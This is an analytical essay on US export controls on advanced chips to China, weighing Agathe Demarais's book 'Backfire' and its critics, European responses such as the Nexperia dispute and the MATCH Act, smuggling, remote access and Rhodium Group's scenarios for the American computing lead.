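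In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. This covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances, because of its Chinese parent, Wingtech. The next day the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's main decisions, citing poor governance and denying that it had acted under American pressure. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, and carmakers ran short. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, argues that unilateral controls leave allies to fend for themselves. The case only partly supports this argument, because the Dutch intervention helped provoke China's export block.

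Demarais does not make this argument in her reply to reviewers. She complains there that the American debate often neglects how China will respond to de-risking, but she describes only financial responses, although China had by then been restricting exports of gallium and germanium for more than a year. The responses she lists are less use of the dollar, the CIPS payment system and the digital renminbi.

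### What Demarais wants Europe to do

Her main proposal is an EU Economic Security Network, modelled partly on the European Medicines Agency, in which national officials would share information and agree on common practice. *No brain, no brawn*, which she wrote for ECFR in March 2025 with the political scientist Abraham Newman, argues that the EU has the economic weight to pursue its foreign policy goals but lacks the institutions to do so. The EU adopts sanctions and each member state then applies them in its own way, so a company refused a licence in one country can try another.

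Technology is a small part of the paper. Demarais and Newman name ASML as one of the European companies with a critical role in global supply chains. They want the network to start with sanctions and add export controls on critical technologies later. They point out that different officials handle sanctions on Russia and export controls on China, even though controls on China also affect Russia's military because trade between the two countries is growing. They treat export controls as something Europe should learn to use rather than reject.

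The problem Demarais and Newman describe did arise with chips. CSIS's *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update* says that American controls on advanced semiconductors "ran through The Hague rather than Brussels", which confused the European Commission's efforts to build a more uniform approach. According to Just Security, the Commission had no part in the 2023 talks at first because the Dutch firm ASML is Europe's only major supplier of lithography machines. But ASML relies on mirrors and lasers that only German firms make, so Germany had a stake in the outcome too. The network Demarais and Newman propose might have given Berlin and Brussels an earlier say, but the Dutch would still have made the decision, since the proposal leaves licence applications to member states.

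Demarais's later papers are about American pressure more generally. The summary of PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Ride the wave*, her 2025 brief on Trump's economic policy, advises Europeans to stay united, avoid retaliation that would hurt their own economies and skip "futile fights over US policies that will not change". It recommends using access to the EU's digital services market as leverage but does not mention chip controls. *Europe's strategic options to counter US economic coercion under Trump 2.0*, which she wrote with Gehrke and Torreblanca in 2026, takes a firmer line and sets out ways to mitigate, deter and escalate. The levers it discusses include Europe's reliance on the dollar.

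In April 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, says that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026), a Global Times article that draws on Reuters, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" two days later.

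Chinese state media have an obvious interest in such a quarrel, but the statements are on the record. They mark a change from 2019 and 2023, when the Dutch gave way with little open support from the rest of the EU. This is the best evidence so far that pressure over chips has produced the kind of collective resistance one would expect from Demarais's argument. She appears not to have published any comment on the bill, and her advice to avoid futile fights does not settle what she would say about it, because Congress could still change or drop it.

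### Can the friction be worth it?

McDowell thinks Nord Stream 2 was worth a quarrel with allies because of what happened after Russia invaded Ukraine. Europe's dependence on Russian energy weakened its first response, he writes, and forced the United States to accept exemptions for Russian oil and gas. Putin would have had even more leverage if the pipeline had been operating. McDowell concludes that the Americans had been right and the Europeans "exceedingly naïve".

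American sanctions delayed the Nord Stream 2 pipeline but did not stop it. They drove away the ship laying it in December 2019, but Russia finished the work in 2021, and Germany did not refuse to certify it until days before Russia invaded Ukraine. The delay may have been valuable, since without it the pipeline could have been running for some time when the war began.

The argument does not carry over easily to chips. Washington wanted Europeans to stop buying from Russia in the dispute over Nord Stream 2, and the buyers themselves faced the danger of dependence. It now wants Europeans to stop selling ASML's machines to China. The Netherlands loses revenue straight away, while any gain in security is shared with the United States, Japan and Taiwan and is much harder to see. The invasion of Ukraine also settled the pipeline dispute within a few years, but nothing comparable has settled the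 one over chips.

Allied governments do have their own security reasons to restrict sales. When the Dutch government announced its controls in March 2023, it said it wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons and avoid long-term strategic dependence. Its trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, then called for a joint European position, and Just Security reports that the European Commission's trade chief, Valdis Dombrovskis, agreed that "EU-level export controls" were needed. Demarais and Newman's point about Russia is another reason, and it should matter more in Europe than in Washington.

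CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) argues that the Netherlands is neglecting these interests. It cites a Financial Times report that Chinese manufacturers were upgrading old ASML machines to produce 7-nanometre chips, and says ASML still sells equipment to Chinese customers and services it. Sefcovic, however, said in November that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". If CNAS is right, the Dutch have good reason to tighten their rules whatever Congress does. But the MATCH Act could make this harder, because a Dutch government that has called the bill an attack on its sovereignty would find it awkward to adopt similar limits voluntarily.

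## Whether the controls achieve their aims

Demarais judges economic pressure by defining its goals and then assessing each one separately. She set out this method in December 2024, in her reply in Jentleson and colleagues, and applied it to the Western sanctions against Russia. She identified three goals: to show Moscow and Kyiv that the West was resolved and united, to make it harder for Russia to pay for and equip its war, and to gradually deprive the Russian energy industry of Western technology. She concluded that the sanctions were "both imperfect and working". Russia had got around some of the export controls on semiconductors, but a price cap had pushed its oil onto longer and costlier voyages to India. She had been more enthusiastic about the sanctions in the 2023 Brookings interview.

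Demarais's method is weakest at identifying what caused a result. She cites a $6.8 billion loss at Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, as a sign that the measures on gas are working. She then notes that Western sanctions do not target Russia's gas exports to Europe and that Russia cut those exports itself. The effect of chip controls can be misjudged in the same way, because a Chinese AI company can fall behind for lack of money or research talent as well as chips.

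Demarais gave her most direct verdict on the chip controls in June 2024, when she told Kuo that the US strategy of keeping the technological gap with China intact "will probably fail". She said the controls were prompting Beijing to pour public money into self-sufficiency, and that it was probably only a matter of time before Chinese firms could make the most advanced chips. In an October 2023 commentary for PubAffairs Bruxelles, she had called semiconductors key components of military gear and said that the controls that really mattered came from the United States, but she did not judge whether they worked. In her December 2024 reply, she neither repeated nor withdrew the June verdict, which predates the H20 and H200 licences and so does not cover them.

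Demarais's test, whether the controls keep the gap "intact", is more demanding than Jake Sullivan's stated aim of as large a lead as possible. Controls that only slow the shrinking of the American lead would fail her test but still serve his aim.

In her reply, Demarais did not assess the chip controls against each of their goals. Others can do so, but the conclusions would not be hers. The official purpose of the October 2022 rules was broad enough to cover three aims: keeping advanced chips from China's military, slowing Chinese AI, and preserving the American lead.

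### Keeping chips from China's military

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of advanced processors, but a military laboratory can do useful work with a few servers. Small quantities are also the easiest to smuggle. In January 2024, Reuters reported that military bodies, state AI institutes and universities had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips, citing Chinese tender documents.

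The wider black market is much bigger. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it.

Sanders, an analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief, argues that the AI chip controls work even with this level of smuggling, because they impose "a large differential cost on China's AI development". This is a good argument about an industry that needs hundreds of thousands of chips and has to worry about price, but it is weaker for an army, which can pay several times the market price for a few hundred.

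The controls also cannot stop China's military from using civilian software. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Chinese companies also release strong models for anyone to download. Denying the military good AI therefore depends mostly on holding back China's whole AI industry.

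It is easy to show that the controls are "imperfect" in achieving this aim, but hard to show that they are "working". They have probably made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive for the Chinese military, but they have not stopped it from getting them.

### Slowing Chinese AI

Chinese developers have provided some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer that his company's biggest barrier was access to high-end chips, not money (cited in Thorbecke's 2025 Bloomberg column). In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek says that the model's world knowledge is narrower than that of its leading American rivals because DeepSeek used less computing power to train it. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win sympathy or subsidies, but they are less likely to spend heavily because of one that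 does not exist. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly stockpiled orders for Nvidia's H20 chips in early 2025 because they expected a ban (Thorbecke 2025).

On the other side, The Cipher Brief reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about making advanced chips in China. But Ren had reason to sound optimistic, since he sells chips and was speaking to the head of a government that subsidises them.

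The United States also leads China in estimates of total computing power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025) puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputing resources at nearly 75%. This matches a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which put China's share at about 15%. Epoch's data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, so the shares are rough.

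The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than one might expect from these figures. Epoch calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, drew the most attention and came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to fall just within the 2022 limits and which Washington banned in 2023. So although many people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, it is better evidence that the first version of the rules was too loose.

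A large gap in chips can produce a small gap in models, and the faster the whole field improves, the shorter the delay a given chip shortage causes. For a rough calculation, suppose that developers' methods improve so that each year they need only 1/r of the computing power to get the same performance. A country with 1/G as much computing power as its rival then trails by ln(G)/ln(r) years, if nothing else differs. With a sevenfold gap, the lag is about 21 months if r is 3, and about 10 months if r is 10.

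Chinese developers can learn from published research and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation narrows the gap in models without narrowing the gap in chips, so a small lag in models does not prove that chips hardly matter.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers could also rent banned chips in data centres abroad without breaking the rules. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia.

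This was a hole in the rules rather than a failure to enforce them, and the Commerce Department moved to close it on 16 November 2026. The new regulation restricts China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026). According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), it also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, through which chips are likely to leak to China. On 23 November the department put seven Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium cites reports that the listing had stalled for months.

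It is too early to know what the rule has done. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) relays a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. Tao writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with no reason to favor American policy, but acknowledges that frontier training in China faces challenges. The Chinese analysts Tao cites expect a partial constraint on computing power and a faster move to domestic chips for cheap everyday AI services.

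Critics of the administration's enforcement often want stronger controls. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China can exploit. If they are right, the record since 2022 understates what well-enforced controls could do. But governments may always enforce such rules badly when a powerful company and a trade negotiation are at stake, in which case the record is a fair measure of what the policy can achieve.

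### Preserving the American lead

Demarais's 2024 verdict was about this aim, and two assessments from late 2026 are relevant to it. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China's technological progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants the United States to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own innovation. His view of the long run is close to Demarais's, though he gives the delay more credit than she did in the Kuo interview.

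Rhodium Group puts numbers on the delay. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two policies. In the first, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The American advantage in 2027 is sevenfold under the first policy and twelvefold under the second. By 2030 it depends heavily on how fast China increases its own chip production:

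| US advantage in computing power, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger lead in both columns. But in these scenarios Chinese production doesn't depend on American policy, while the self-sufficiency argument is that the controls speed it up. If strict enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the United States would move from the top left of the table to the bottom right, with the same fivefold advantage. It would have given up its Chinese sales without increasing its lead in 2030, although its lead would have been larger in the years before. If the controls speed up Chinese production by less than that, they still increase the lead.

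So Rhodium's figures are compatible with both Wessner's conclusion and the case for strict controls. Wessner is concerned with lasting leadership, which no scenario ending in 2030 can settle. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and White House advisers go in and out of favour.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of the controls argue that they buy time, and few describe them as a complete barrier. Even sceptics accept that buying time is the aim. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the think tank Chatham House, argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. But it says the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make companies verify where their AI chips are, is meant to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more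 time.

Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau under Biden, defends the policy in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has made the most detailed case for it. On a CSIS podcast in December 2025, he rated common arguments against the controls as fact, fiction or something in between. That month he also estimated that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and that this would fall to about 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. His estimate counts new chips from two companies, so it is not comparable with Rhodium's figures for all the computing power that each country can use. It explains why he thinks the American advantage will grow as long as China has to rely on its own chips.

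The Foundation for American Innovation, however, calls the American lead tenuous, because most of the computing capacity the world will need in the 2030s does not exist yet. On this view, today's 75% share matters less than who gets future chips, so the foundation opposes selling them to China.

By the rough formula above, moving from a sevenfold to a twelvefold advantage in 2027 would set China back by about six more months if r is 3, and by about three if r is 10. Whether a delay of a few months justifies the controls' drawbacks depends on how AI will develop, which is disputed. Rhodium reports that Anthropic and many China hawks expect AI systems to be able to build their own successors without human help, and think the first country to get there could gain a decisive lead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others regard this as one more step in ordinary development and say that tighter controls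 would only hasten Chinese self-reliance. If the hawks are right, a delay of a few months at the right moment could matter more than anything that happens to the chip industry in the 2030s. If Huang is right, the long run matters more, and Demarais's 2024 verdict becomes a much stronger objection to the controls.

### What Drezner and Jentleson object to

Two of the academics in Jentleson and colleagues doubt that *Backfire* gives policymakers enough to make such judgements. Drezner, the harsher of the two, calls the book "something of a muddle" because Demarais says in the preface that it is neither for nor against sanctions and in the conclusion that their peak has passed. He finds some of the analysis superficial and says that large portions appear to come straight from Economist Intelligence Unit reports. He also lists historical mistakes, none of which affects her argument about chips.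 For instance, Demarais writes that the United States began to use sanctions for foreign policy in the 1950s, which overlooks the Embargo Act of 1807.

Drezner's complaint that events have overtaken the book is more relevant. Demarais wrote that there was "no consensus in Washington's corridors of power" about decoupling from China. Drezner replied that this was no longer true, which was reasonable at the time because the Biden administration had kept Trump's restrictions and added to them. Few in Washington now call for a complete break, but on chips Demarais's sentence describes December 2026 better than Drezner's correction does. Since 2025 the White House has licensed chips that many in Congress wanted to keep from China, and Rhodium describes hawks and doves competing for Trump's support.

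Jentleson, who wrote the introduction to the roundtable, complains that the book offers few alternatives to sanctions. He also objects that Demarais criticises officials for failing to weigh gains against costs, yet dismisses the idea of building such an assessment into policymaking as "crystal ball, fortune telling". The second complaint is more serious for anyone applying her work to chips. A government in 2026 can use a goal-by-goal review to judge whether the 2022 rules worked, but officials had to decide on those rules before they could see the results.

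Her later statements are closer to Jentleson's position than the book is. She told Kuo that sanctions require a careful assessment of the target, Western leverage and the goals, but that this may be impossible at the time because governments usually impose sanctions in response to fast-moving events such as war. That time pressure does not explain the chip controls, because Washington had been restricting Huawei for more than three years before October 2022 and faced no sudden crisis when it widened the rules.

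Ashford writes in her review that the book is perhaps weakest on what would happen if the United States lost its leverage. The country might suffer serious economic damage, or it might only lose the use of a tool. The difference matters for chips because, if the only drawback of using the controls now is that they will stop working in ten years, Washington has little reason to save them for later. Demarais's case depends on the further claim that the controls will leave the United States worse off than if it had never used them.

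Her reply addresses some of this criticism. She points out how early she wrote the book, which explains much of what Drezner finds dated, and she updates her account of Russia and of US policy towards China. She also says that Washington and its allies should work out in advance how sanctions would need to change in a conflict over Taiwan. This is a form of the assessment that Jentleson wanted, although she does not present it as an answer to him. She quotes Ashford and McDowell several times but never names Drezner or responds to his list of errors. She notes that Washington has added industrial policy and cooperation with allies to its export controls, but does not say whether it should rely on them instead of the controls.
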